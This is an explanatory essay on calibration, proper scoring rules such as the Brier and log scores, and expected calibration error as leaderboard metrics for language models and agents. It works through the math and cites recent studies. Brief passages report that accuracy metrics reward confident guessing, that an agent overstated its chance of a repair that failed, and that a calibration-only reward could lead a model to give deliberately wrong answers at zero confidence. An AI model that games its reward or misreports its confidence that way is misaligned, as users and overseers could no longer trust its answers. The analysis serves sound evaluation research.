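# Calibration and Proper Scoring Rules as Leaderboard Metrics for Predictive AI

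## What is being scored, and what a leaderboard does

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many claims a 70% probability, about 70% of them turn out true. A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and the actual outcome into a score, and it is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating its true belief. The best-known proper rules are the Brier score and the log score, which meteorologists have long used to grade weather forecasts. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI systems by their scores on a fixed set of tests. Its headline metric, the number it sorts by, is usually accuracy (the share of all questions that a system answers correctly) or task success rate (the share of assigned tasks that it completes), neither of which depends on how sure the system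 was.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) quotes a question from SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions: in which years was the Mexican general Antonio López de Santa Anna vice president? Suppose one system guesses a pair of years without comment, and another gives the same years but adds that it is 60% sure. An accuracy table credits both systems with one correct answer if the years are right and gives neither any credit if they are wrong.

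If two systems answer the same number of questions correctly, an accuracy leaderboard gives them the same score, even if only one reports useful confidence levels. Adding more questions doesn't change this. Suppose the first system reports no confidence, while the second attaches 90% to answers that prove right nine times in ten and 30% to answers that prove right three times in ten. A historian using the second system would know which dates to look up, but with the first would have to check every date or trust them all.

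### Forecasts, answers and tasks

A system can report a confidence level for a future event, a question whose answer the examiner already knows, or a task it is about to attempt. The same scoring rules apply to all three, but the practical difficulties differ.

When a system forecasts a future event, such as whether a central bank will cut its rate by June, nobody knows the answer yet, so it can't have leaked into the system's training data. But the examiner has to wait for the outcome before scoring the forecast. A single outcome is also weak evidence of how good the forecasts are, because a 60% forecast allows for the event not happening. The examiner needs many forecasts to see a pattern.

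Questions with known answers are quicker to grade. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 multiple-choice questions that the first author wrote by hand and kept private. Some are spatial puzzles or calculations. Others ask for a word in a well-known book, or for a fact that only someone who was there could know, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. A model that has no information about the four options should state 25% confidence, and the better models tended to do so on questions like the one about the kiosk. But they picked the right option far more often than one time in four, perhaps because some options were more plausible than others, so they were somewhat underconfident even on these questions.

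An agent's estimate of its chance of finishing a task is a different sort of claim, because it covers a whole chain of actions, any of which may go wrong. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a software engineer who wants to know whether an AI agent can repair a faulty login service. The estimated chance of success is 72% before the work begins, 78% during it, and 92% when the finished repair is reviewed. A further review, with instructions to look for bugs, lowers the estimate only to 85%. The repair then fails. A task success rate would include that failure but not the four estimates.

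### Three ways to get a confidence figure

A language model's answer does not come with a probability, so researchers have to construct one. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) groups their methods into three families: token probabilities, agreement among repeated samples, and verbalized confidence.

**Token probabilities.** A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Token confidence is the probability that the model gave to its own answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists several versions of it, including the probability of a single token (such as the letter of a multiple-choice option), the probability of the whole answer, and that probability adjusted for length. The adjustment is needed because the probability of a long answer is a product of many numbers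 below one, so long answers get low probabilities whatever their content. A more serious problem is that token confidence measures the probability of a particular wording. When a fact can be correctly worded in two ways, the
 probability is divided between them, so each wording has a lower probability than the fact itself.

Outsiders often cannot get token probabilities. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, a page for developers who reach its Claude models through OpenAI's software kit, states that the service ignores requests for them and always leaves that field of the response empty. Microsoft says its Azure cloud service does not support them for OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Users report mixed results on OpenAI's own service. In a developer-forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one user posted the standard refusal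 for reasoning models, while others obtained token probabilities from some GPT-5 versions with reasoning switched off. Several of those versions returned a server error when a user asked for more than one candidate token per position.

Even when a model's internal probabilities are available, they may be a poor measure of its confidence. A reasoning model's answer is usually settled by its reasoning before it writes the answer out, so a probability near 100% on the last few tokens may show only that the answer matches that reasoning. The training that turns a raw model into an assistant can also distort the internal probabilities, as ffrench-Constant and colleagues note, citing earlier research.

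The simplest alternative is verbalized confidence, which means asking the system how confident it is. In ConfidenceBench, every question ends with a request for an option from A to D and a probability from 0 to 100. This method works with any system that accepts text and needs only one response per question, but the probability a system gives depends on how the examiner asks for it.

It is unsettled how much a model's measured confidence depends on the way it is asked for. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small open models for their confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice between answering and passing, with one point for a right answer and two points off for a wrong one. If the formats measured the same thing,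 a model's results in one should track its results in another. The correlations were only 0.13, 0.25 and slightly below zero, against the 0.60 that the researchers had set in advance as the mark of a stable signal. Nearly nine in ten of the numerical replies were 90 or higher, but the model passed on about a quarter of those questions, even though answering has a positive expected score under that scoring whenever confidence is above two-thirds.

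These models had at most 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and larger ones may be steadier. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) held the answers fixed, reworded the request, and found much smaller shifts in stated confidence, averaging 4 to 8 percentage points across two model families. Those shifts still moved 4% to 9% of the answers across an 80% threshold, which matters to anyone who uses such a threshold to decide which answers to check.

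**Agreement among repeated samples.** Language models usually choose their tokens partly at random, so an examiner can ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. *Why language models hallucinate* reports that an open-source model, asked three times for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, a researcher on the subject, answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, as his birthday is in autumn. The disagreement suggested that the answers were unreliable, which no single answer would have shown. The method needs no access to the model's internals, but ten samples take roughly ten times as much computation as one, and the examiner needs a way to recognise when two differently worded replies mean the same thing.

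It also fails when a model consistently gives the same wrong answer. Meyer and colleagues compared each answer with three further samples on 100 trivia questions. All three samples agreed with the wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight.

The comparisons don't yield a clear winner either. On 842 questions for which they had every signal, Ghosh and colleagues found that agreement among ten samples was about twice as good as verbalized confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. Meyer and colleagues found that verbalized confidence did better, ranking a right answer above a wrong one about 95% of the time, compared with less than 80% for agreement. However, they used only three extra samples, which gives a coarse measure of agreement, and each model made only eight or nine errors, so the percentages are uncertain. Earlier studies also disagree,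 and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* reports that which signal looks better can depend on how the comparison is measured, even when the answers are the same.

A leaderboard of confidence scores ranks each model together with the method used to extract its confidence, and a different prompt might change the order. Whoever runs the leaderboard therefore has to use the same method for every entrant. If the leaderboard includes closed commercial models, that method will in practice be verbalized confidence, or repeated sampling if someone will pay for it.

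### The leaderboard as an incentive

The choice of headline metric matters because leaderboards influence which models get built and used. Kalai and colleagues, a team from OpenAI and the Georgia Institute of Technology, write that developers in effect optimize benchmark scores throughout development, when they select data, architectures and training algorithms, and that evaluations then inform which models are deployed. They state this as fact without measuring it, though some of them are well placed to know how models are developed.

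According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a developer in the last stage of work on a new model typically has several versions, each better at some things and all roughly equal overall, and must choose one for official release. A clear lead on an arena-style leaderboard, where people vote between the answers of competing models, can decide that choice. Suppose one version answers 80% of a test correctly and gives well-calibrated confidence levels, while another answers 81% correctly and gives every answer with complete certainty. A developer who chooses by accuracy releases the second, even without wanting an overconfident model. The same preference can affect every earlier comparison between two datasets or two training methods. Accuracy also counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer, so it rewards guessing.

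Organizations use benchmark rankings to choose models, and the rankings influence procurement, deployment spending and research investment, according to *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026). *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that a model's rank correlates with its commercial adoption. This correlation does not prove that customers follow the rankings, since a better model would both rank higher and sell more. But developers who believe that customers follow them have a reason to pursue a higher rank. The same paper examines the crudest way to do so, which is to train a model on the test questions.

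Small gaps between the top systems may be due to luck. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, Xu and colleagues estimated that chance had added 0.9 percentage points to the 79.2% score shared by the two leaders. They also placed 13 of the 173 entrants in a leading group whose order could not be determined from the test results.

ConfidenceBench suggests that ranking models by confidence instead of accuracy changes the order, though less dramatically at the top than its summary implies. The most accurate of its 15 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated, but its Brier score matched that of the winner, Claude Opus 4.6, to three decimal places. The difference between accuracy and calibration is clearer in the result for a human volunteer, who had one minute per question and internet access. The volunteer answered 70.5% of the questions correctly, against 82.7%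 for Gemini, yet had a Brier score within 0.002 of Gemini's. Five of the 15 models scored worse than someone who picks an option at random and always states 25% confidence. Some of those five had reasonable accuracy, so an accuracy table would not show a buyer the problem.

### Systems that advise and systems that act

How much a buyer loses by not seeing a system's confidence depends on what the system is for. Systems range from advisory ones, which give answers, forecasts or probabilities and leave the decision and the action to people, to autonomous agents, which take actions through tools over many steps to complete a task.

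A forecasting assistant is near the advisory end. A shipping manager asks how likely a strike is at a certain port before March, reads "35%", and decides whether to send the cargo elsewhere. A coding agent, near the other end, receives a description of a fault, searches the code, edits files, runs programs and submits a repair. The tasks Kaddour and colleagues used required changes to about 107 lines across four files on average, and a single attempt could take about fifteen minutes.

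Many arrangements fall in between, and the same model can serve at either end. Kaddour and colleagues used each of their models in both roles, with one copy writing the repair and another estimating whether it would work. They also describe a setup in which repairs with low estimates go to a human reviewer and the rest go straight through. Where such a system falls on the range depends on the threshold its owner sets.

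The 35% is the product the shipping manager is paying for. A coding agent uses its confidence estimate at most internally, to determine whether to continue, stop or ask for help, and a customer who counts finished repairs may never see it. Scoring confidence therefore evaluates the whole output of a forecasting assistant but only a small part of what a coding agent does.

Could a score for confidence serve as a leaderboard's headline metric, and what would happen if it did? It would have to resist gaming, compare systems fairly and mean something to a buyer. The first question also involves why accuracy and task success rate have been the headline metrics so far. On the second, developers build towards the headline number, so a leaderboard that rewards calibrated uncertainty might favour systems that advise people over systems that act for them. That argument depends on several premises,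 though, and an agent that stops to ask at the right times might also do well.

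## Proper scoring rules: the Brier score and the log score

A headline metric has to stay reliable when developers optimize for it. For a confidence score, the main requirement is that a system can't gain by reporting a probability other than its actual estimate. The meteorologist Glenn Brier took up this problem in 1950. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), he was the first to look for a scoring rule that a dishonest forecaster could not game.

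The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. A forecaster's overall score is the average across its forecasts, and lower is better.

The log score, which goes back at least to I. J. Good in 1952, uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. As a loss, it is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, so a forecast of 70% has a loss of 0.36 if the event happens and 1.20 if it doesn't. In 1956, John McCarthy was the first to clearly state the property that the two scores share. The name "proper" apparently came later, from a 1968 paper by Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy.

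### Why honesty gives the best expected score

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but states q. With probability p the event happens and the forecaster loses (1 − q)². With probability 1 − p it doesn't happen and the forecaster loses q². The expected Brier loss is therefore

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Multiplying out both sides confirms that they are equal. The term p(1 − p) doesn't contain q, so the forecaster's report can't change it. The other term is a square, so it is never negative, and it is zero only when q = p. Any report other than the true belief therefore has a worse expected score, which makes the Brier score strictly proper.

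For the log score, the expected loss is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its derivative with respect to q is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is negative when q is below p, zero at p and positive above it. The expected loss is therefore lowest only at q = p, so the log score is strictly proper too.

Absolute error, the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, isn't proper. Its expected value is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, which is linear in q, so the best report is always 0 or 1 unless p is exactly one half. The table gives the expected loss under each rule for a forecaster whose true belief is 0.7.

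| Stated probability | Brier | Log | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

Under absolute error, this forecaster does best by claiming certainty. A leaderboard that ranked systems by absolute error would push developers towards the overconfidence it was meant to discourage. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, make the same point about the linear score, which equals the probability (or probability density) a forecaster gave to the outcome. They call it intuitively appealing but improper.

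Accuracy is a proper scoring rule, but not a strictly proper one. If a yes-or-no forecast counts as correct whenever the outcome it rates as more likely occurs, forecasters can't improve their expected score by misreporting their beliefs. But a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 gets the same score for any report from 0.51 to 1.0.

All these proofs assume that the forecaster is trying to get the best expected score, which may not hold if the reward goes only to whoever finishes first.

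### Where the two scores part

The Brier and log scores differ most for forecasts near 0% and 100%. If an event happens, forecasts of 1% and 0.1% receive Brier scores of 0.980 and 0.998, and log losses of 4.6 and 6.9. Although the second forecast gave the event a tenth of the probability, its Brier score is only 0.018 higher. A forecast of 0% receives the maximum Brier score of 1 and an infinite log loss.

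This can reverse a ranking. Suppose a certain kind of equipment failure happens 2% of the time, and one forecaster always gives it a probability of 0.1% while another always gives it 8%. The first has the better expected Brier score (0.020 against 0.023), but the second has the better expected log score (0.132 against 0.139). Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper rules will inevitably rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with infinite data. Being proper guarantees that a rule ranks a perfect forecaster first, but it doesn't determine how the rule orders the others.

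The log score is the better headline metric when decisions depend on small probabilities. An equipment insurer, for example, needs to know whether a risk is one in a hundred or one in a thousand. But the log score is fragile for language models that state their confidence in round numbers, because one wrong answer at 100% gives a system an infinite average loss, however good its other answers are. Leaderboard operators therefore have to set a floor on the probabilities. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) clips every forecast to between 0.1% and 99.9%, which limits the log loss to about 6.9. A floor of one in a million would have doubled that limit. The floor is in effect part of the scoring rule, because two leaderboards with different floors could rank the same systems differently.

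The Brier score needs no floor, and one terrible forecast can't dominate the average. It is also easier to interpret, since always stating 50% gives a score of 0.25. It seems the safer choice for a general leaderboard of chatbots that state their own confidence. Among human forecasting tournaments, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score.

When a question has more than two possible answers, the log score depends only on the probability given to the correct one, while the Brier score also depends on how the forecaster divided the rest among the wrong ones. Suppose two systems each give 50% to the correct option out of three. One puts the other 50% on a single wrong option, and the other splits it evenly between the two wrong options. Their log losses are equal, but the even split has the better Brier score, 0.375 against 0.5. These Brier scores are the sum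 of the squared errors for all the options. According to *The theory of proper scoring rules*, a guide that accompanies the scoringrules software library, this version gives twice the usual figure when there are only two options. Brier scores from different sources are therefore directly comparable only if they use the same version.

### Whose losses a score counts

One way to judge what a Brier score of 0.17 is worth to a buyer is to work out how much people would lose by acting on the forecasts.

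Suppose the shipping manager from the earlier example can reroute the cargo for $20,000, and that having it stuck in a port strike would cost $100,000. The manager should reroute whenever the probability of a strike is above 20%. Rerouting when there is no strike wastes $20,000, while failing to reroute when there is one costs $80,000 more than rerouting would have. These losses are 0.2 and 0.8 of the $100,000 at stake. In general, a decision-maker whose threshold for acting is c loses a share c of the amount at stake by acting needlessly and 1 − c by failing to act when needed.

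Suppose many managers act on the same forecast q, and their thresholds c are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If the strike happens, the managers with thresholds above q have failed to act and each lose 1 − c, so the average loss across all managers is (1 − q)²/2. If there is no strike, the managers with thresholds below q have acted needlessly and each lose c, so the average loss is q²/2. In both cases, the Brier score of the forecast is twice the average loss.

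In 1989 the statistician Mark Schervish showed that, apart from some technicalities, every proper score for yes-or-no events has this form. The scores differ only in how much weight they give to each threshold. According to Gneiting and Raftery, the Brier score weights all thresholds equally, and the log score weights a threshold c by 1/(c(1 − c)). The log score therefore gives someone who should act at a 1% risk about 25 times as much weight as someone who should act at 50%. Accuracy puts all its weight on the 50% threshold, so it gives none to someone who needs to know whether a risk is 1% or 10%.

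This explains the reversal in the equipment example. The forecaster who always states 0.1% misleads everyone with a threshold between 0.1% and 2%, and the one who always states 8% misleads everyone with a threshold between 2% and 8%. The second range is wider, but the log score gives more weight to the first.

Choosing a scoring rule therefore means choosing how much weight to give decision-makers with different thresholds, and no rule is neutral. The calculation also assumes that people take the forecast at face value and face a simple choice with known consequences. Few leaderboard operators know much about their users' thresholds, so equal weights are a reasonable default, but an insurer or a hospital may have good reason to prefer different weights.

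Leonard Savage described proper scores in another way in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery later made his result rigorous. Under the Brier score, an honest forecaster's expected loss, plotted against its belief p, is the curve p(1 − p), which is zero at both ends and highest in the middle. If a forecaster always makes the same report, its expected loss is a straight line that touches the curve where the belief equals the report. The curve bends downwards, so the line never goes below it, and no fixed report can have a lower expected loss than honest reporting. Every proper rule has a curve of this kind, and a proper rule can be built from any such curve.

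### What a Brier score is made of

A good Brier score can come from accurate confidence levels, from telling likely events apart from unlikely ones, or simply from easy questions. Murphy showed in 1973 how to separate these. Group the forecasts by stated probability, and note how often the event happened in each group. Then

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency in each group, weighted by group size. Despite the name, lower is better, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster scores zero. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency. It measures discrimination, and higher is better. Uncertainty is the overall frequency multiplied by one minus itself, and depends only on the questions.

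Suppose that 30% of a set of events happen, so uncertainty is 0.21. A forecaster who says 30% every time is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, and gets a Brier score of 0.21. A second forecaster divides the events into two equal groups, forecasts 10% for one and 50% for the other, and is right about both frequencies. Resolution is now 0.04, which lowers the score to 0.17. A third uses the same groups but forecasts 0% and 60%. These errors add 0.01 to the reliability term, for a score of 0.18. The third forecaster still beats the first, despite being worse calibrated. A buyer would probably agree with that order, since the first forecaster gives every event the same probability. Expected calibration error, a popular measure of the average gap between confidence and accuracy, would rank the first forecaster above the third, because it reflects only something like the reliability term.

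Brier scores from different question sets aren't comparable because of the uncertainty term. If the events in a set are very rare, even a forecaster who always predicts the base rate scores close to zero. Gneiting and Raftery therefore limit direct comparison to forecasters who faced exactly the same situations.

Meteorologists often deal with this by converting the result to a skill score, which is 0 for a reference forecast (such as the historical average) and 1 for a perfect one. A skill score would be easier to interpret as a headline number, but skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper. Murphy found that the gain from dishonest reports under the Brier skill score becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows, so the problem mainly affects leaderboards with few forecasts.

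### When a system chooses the claim it rates

So far the examiner has chosen the event. The shipping manager asks about a strike at a particular port, and the forecaster can't switch to an easier question. But a chatbot that answers a factual question chooses an answer and then states how likely that answer is to be right. This creates a loophole, because the chatbot's choice of answer determines the event it is scored on.

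A system that correctly reports a probability p that its answer is right has an expected Brier loss of p(1 − p). If it is 60% sure of its answer about Santa Anna's vice-presidency, it should expect to lose 0.24. But it could answer that he was vice president in the 1650s, state 0% confidence, and lose nothing. The rule is working as designed, because 0% is an honest probability for an absurd answer. It rewards honest confidence in whatever answer the system gives, even a bad one. The log score has the same flaw.

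A system's score can be misleading even when no one is exploiting the loophole. On a four-option test, someone who picks at random and states 25% has an expected Brier loss of 0.1875. A system that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% has a worse expected loss, 0.24, even though almost anyone would prefer it to the guesser. A calibrated system that states the same confidence on every question has to be right more than 75% of the time to beat the guesser. ConfidenceBench has this format, so some of its models did poorly against a random guesser partly because of the scoring, not only because of their calibration.

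One solution is to ask for a probability for every option. The examiner then chooses the claims again, so the ordinary proofs apply. This works for multiple choice, but not for open questions with an enormous number of possible answers.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, offer a repair that works for open questions. They were concerned with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. They warn that a reward for calibration alone could lead larger models to give deliberately wrong answers with zero confidence. Their own reward gives one point for a correct answer and then subtracts the Brier loss. A correct answer with confidence q earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

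p − [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (q − p)².

For any given answer, the best confidence to state is still q = p. The expected reward is then p², which rises with p, so the best answer is the one most likely to be right. The expected reward is now 0 for the absurd answer at 0%, 0.36 for the honest answer at 60%, and about 0.06 for the random guesser.

The log score can't simply replace the Brier score in this formula. With one point for a correct answer, a system that is less than about 65% sure would still score better by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence. A larger bonus narrows the range of beliefs where this happens but never eliminates it, because the log loss changes steeply near zero. Damani and colleagues show that the formula works with any proper rule whose losses are bounded, so a log score with a floor would work if the bonus were big enough.

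They tested the reward on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using 20,000 questions that require facts from two different paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had incomplete evidence. The table shows the results on new questions of the same kind. Its last column, accuracy minus the Brier score, is the average combined reward and could serve as a headline metric.

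| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Expected calibration error | Accuracy minus Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | −0.13 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Same, with confidence from a separate model | 63.0% | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.41 |

The model trained only for correctness had a Brier score of 0.37, a calibration error of 0.37 and an error rate of 37%. Its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. A model with the same error rate would get these figures if it claimed to be 100% sure of every answer. Adding the calibration reward corrected most of these problems but lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. The resulting model would be slightly behind in a table of accuracy but far ahead in a table of the combined score.

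Much of the improvement came from stating a sensible overall level of confidence. If the model had given every answer 62% confidence, its Brier score would have been about 0.235. Distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones lowered the score only from there to 0.21. Training a second model to supply the confidence figures worked almost as well on these questions but required running two models. On six other sets of questions, the combined reward had a clearer advantage, with a Brier score of 0.21 against 0.27 for the two-model arrangement and slightly higher accuracy. Its calibration error there was also 0.21, which is still large.

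Changing the reward improved calibration more than changing the instructions did. When Damani and colleagues told the model trained for correctness to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the combined reward had an error of 0.09 even without that analysis.

A second experiment, on mathematics problems, gave similar results, with accuracy of 72.7% against 72.9% and a fall in calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. One variant, which first learned from another model's written analyses of uncertainty, was even better calibrated, but its accuracy on other subjects dropped to 43.8%, below that of the untrained model. Some ways of improving calibration can therefore reduce accuracy. All these results are for a 7-billion-parameter model and may not carry over to much larger ones.

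### How much the choice of rule matters

All strictly proper rules have the same ideal forecaster. Turtel and colleagues tested whether training on different rules also leads to the same result in practice. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events, such as whether a certain tariff would end by a given date. The model saw only news from before the forecast date. They repeated the training with each of five proper rules as the reward, keeping the data, number of steps and other settings the same.

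Besides the Brier and log scores, they used the spherical score, which is also a classical rule, and two rules from a family that lets the designer choose which thresholds get the most weight. Beta(2,8) gives the most weight to low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) to those near 50%. They then tested each model on 965 questions it had not seen, with five forecasts per question. Lower is better in every column of the table except the last, which measures discrimination as the chance that an event that happened received a higher forecast than one that didn't.

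| Training reward | Log loss | Brier score | Expected calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.513 | 0.1653 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.519 | 0.1648 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.527 | 0.1680 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.522 | 0.1677 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.554 | 0.1731 | 0.095 | 0.737 |
| None (original model) | 0.559 | 0.1861 | 0.110 | 0.725 |

Training with any of the five rules helped. About 28.5% of the test events happened, so a forecaster who always gave that probability would have had a Brier score of 0.204. The original model beat this by 0.018, and the best trained models beat it by 0.039.

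The differences among the trained models are much smaller, and most of them could be due to chance. Each row comes from a single training run, and a different random seed would give somewhat different numbers. Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier conditions with three seeds each. The log-trained models then had a slightly better average Brier score, 0.1651 against 0.1662, and average discrimination was identical. The repeated runs therefore did not support the pattern in the single runs, where each rule appeared to produce the best results on its own measure. With one forecast per question instead of five, Beta(2,8) had the best Brier score.

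Beta(8,8) did look worse than the rest. It gives almost no weight to people whose thresholds are far from 50%, so it barely rewards a model for distinguishing a 3% chance from a 10% chance. That could explain the result, since most of the events in this set didn't happen, but with one seed it remains a guess. The model trained on this rule also wrote about seven times as much text per forecast as the model trained on the spherical rule, so the comparison didn't hold computation constant.

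The Brier-trained and log-trained models did differ consistently across the three seeds in the kinds of error they made. Turtel and colleagues used a statistical model to divide forecasting error into bias (forecasts that are too high or too low overall), lack of information, and noise (variation unrelated to the outcome). The Brier-trained models made better use of information, while the log-trained models had less bias and less noise. Averaging many forecasts cancels much of the noise, so two systems with nearly equal scores may suit different buyers, depending on whether they average forecasts or act on single ones.

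The choice of rule can also affect how a leaderboard ranks existing systems. In the table above, the Brier and log scores give the same order except for the top two systems, which are too close to separate. Rankings differ much more in other comparisons. *ScoringBench* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) cites a 2013 study by Edgar Merkle and Mark Steyvers in which the correlation between Brier and log rankings was only 0.15.

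ScoringBench is a leaderboard that reports many proper scoring rules side by side. It covers models that predict a number from the other columns of a table, such as a house's price from its size and location. The usual leaderboards for these models grade a single best guess, although many of them produce a full range of possible values with probabilities. ScoringBench grades the whole range on 101 datasets. One of its main rules, the continuous ranked probability score, extends the Brier score to numbers. It computes the Brier score for the forecast probability that the value falls below each possible threshold, then adds up the results.

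As of September 2026, the models' ranking depended on the scoring rule, and some models with good point predictions ranked lower when their full predicted distributions were scored. Many of these changes in rank were among models that were nearly equal to begin with. Under the continuous ranked probability score, the top two models had average ranks of 8.72 and 8.73, and the differences between the leaders were negligible by the benchmark's own standard. The gap between the leading pretrained models and several older methods was statistically significant.

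Landsgesell and colleagues also tried adding a conformal method to one of the stronger models. Such methods adjust a model's predictions so that its ranges contain the true value at the stated rate. The adjustment didn't improve the model's results under the proper rules, and the model fell well down the ranking under the continuous ranked probability score. Proper rules reward precision as well as calibration, so correcting only for calibration can make the score worse.

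They recommend that benchmarks report several proper rules, and that users with high stakes choose or design one that reflects how much different errors would harm them. A leaderboard can show scores from several rules in supporting columns, but it still has to sort by one rule. Landsgesell and colleagues argue that forecasters should know that rule in advance, because otherwise they can't tell which errors matter most.

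## Calibration and expected calibration error

The Brier and log scores combine calibration with discrimination. For language models, the usual measure of calibration alone is expected calibration error (ECE).

The statistician Philip Dawid gave the standard definition of calibration in 1982. A weather forecaster is calibrated if, for every probability t, it rains on about a fraction t of the days on which the forecaster said t. Kalai and colleagues explain this definition by starting from weaker requirements. The weakest is that the average forecast match the overall share of rainy days. This is too weak because a forecaster who says 10% before every wet day and 90% before every dry one would pass if half the days were wet. Another requirement, still weaker than Dawid's, is that the average forecast match the share of rainy days among the days when the forecast is above some threshold.

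This definition is hard to check on a short test, because a system may assign 83% confidence to only one answer. Evaluators therefore group answers with similar confidence into bins and check each bin as a whole.

### Ten answers in three bins

Suppose a system answers ten questions and gives a confidence level for each answer. The examiner sorts the answers by confidence into three bins, with boundaries at 50% and 80%.

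| Bin | Stated confidence and result | Average confidence | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 80% | 95 right, 95 right, 85 right, 85 wrong | 90% | 75% | 15 points |
| Above 50%, up to 80% | 70 right, 70 right, 60 right, 60 wrong | 65% | 75% | 10 points |
| Up to 50% | 45 wrong, 35 right | 40% | 50% | 10 points |

ECE is the average of the gaps, weighted by the share of answers in each bin:

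0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.12.

Suppose the examiner uses only two bins, divided at 50%. The upper bin holds eight answers with an average confidence of 77.5%, of which 75% are right. The gap between the two is only 2.5 points, because the overconfidence of the answers above 80% mostly cancels the underconfidence of those between 50% and 80%. ECE falls to 0.04. With a single bin, ECE is zero, since the average confidence and the accuracy are both 70%. If every answer had its own bin, ECE would be 0.38, which is the average absolute error, the improper rule from the previous section.

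The same ten answers can therefore have an ECE from 0 to 0.38, depending on the bins. Splitting a bin cannot lower the ECE, because it only stops errors in opposite directions from cancelling. The Brier score of these answers is 0.21 regardless of the bins. A leaderboard that reports ECE has to fix the bins in advance, and ECEs from different sources are comparable only if they use the same bins.

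A small change in confidence near a bin boundary can also shift the ECE sharply. If the system had given one of its correct answers 81% instead of 85%, the ECE with three bins would be 0.116. At 80%, that answer would drop into the middle bin, and the ECE would jump to 0.155. Smoothed versions of ECE compare confidence with accuracy around each confidence level, without bins, and give the nearest answers the most weight, so a one-point change in confidence has only a small effect. They still need a rule for how wide a range of confidence levels to average over.

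Smoothing can noticeably change a comparison between models. For ConfidenceBench, ffrench-Constant and colleagues computed ECE with ten equal-width bins and also computed a smoothed error for some models. The two leaders had close ECEs, at 0.069 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.086 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Their smoothed errors were further apart, at 0.059 and 0.115 respectively.

Chance also inflates ECE. A system that always says 70%, and has a 70% chance of being right each time, will often get six or eight answers out of ten right instead of seven. Its expected ECE on ten questions is about 0.11, although its calibration is perfect. Gaps in either direction count as positive, so a chance gap in one bin doesn't offset an opposite gap in another, and using more bins usually increases the inflation. According to *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond*,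 the common estimators of calibration error are usually biased and also inconsistent, meaning that they may not approach the true value as the amount of data grows. To address this, the paper links each calibration error to a proper score, which provides an upper bound that is easier to estimate well.

### Calibration without knowledge

Even a perfect estimate of calibration would make a poor headline metric, because it leaves out the resolution term in Murphy's decomposition. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and a forecaster says 50% every day. The ECE is zero, and the Brier score is 0.25. A bolder colleague says 90% on some days and 10% on the others, equally often, when the true rates are 80% and 20%. The colleague's ECE is 0.10 and the Brier score is

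0.8 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.9² = 0.17.

A constant forecast of 50% doesn't help a farmer decide whether to cover the hay. A farmer who covered it whenever the colleague said 90% would make the right call on 80% of days.

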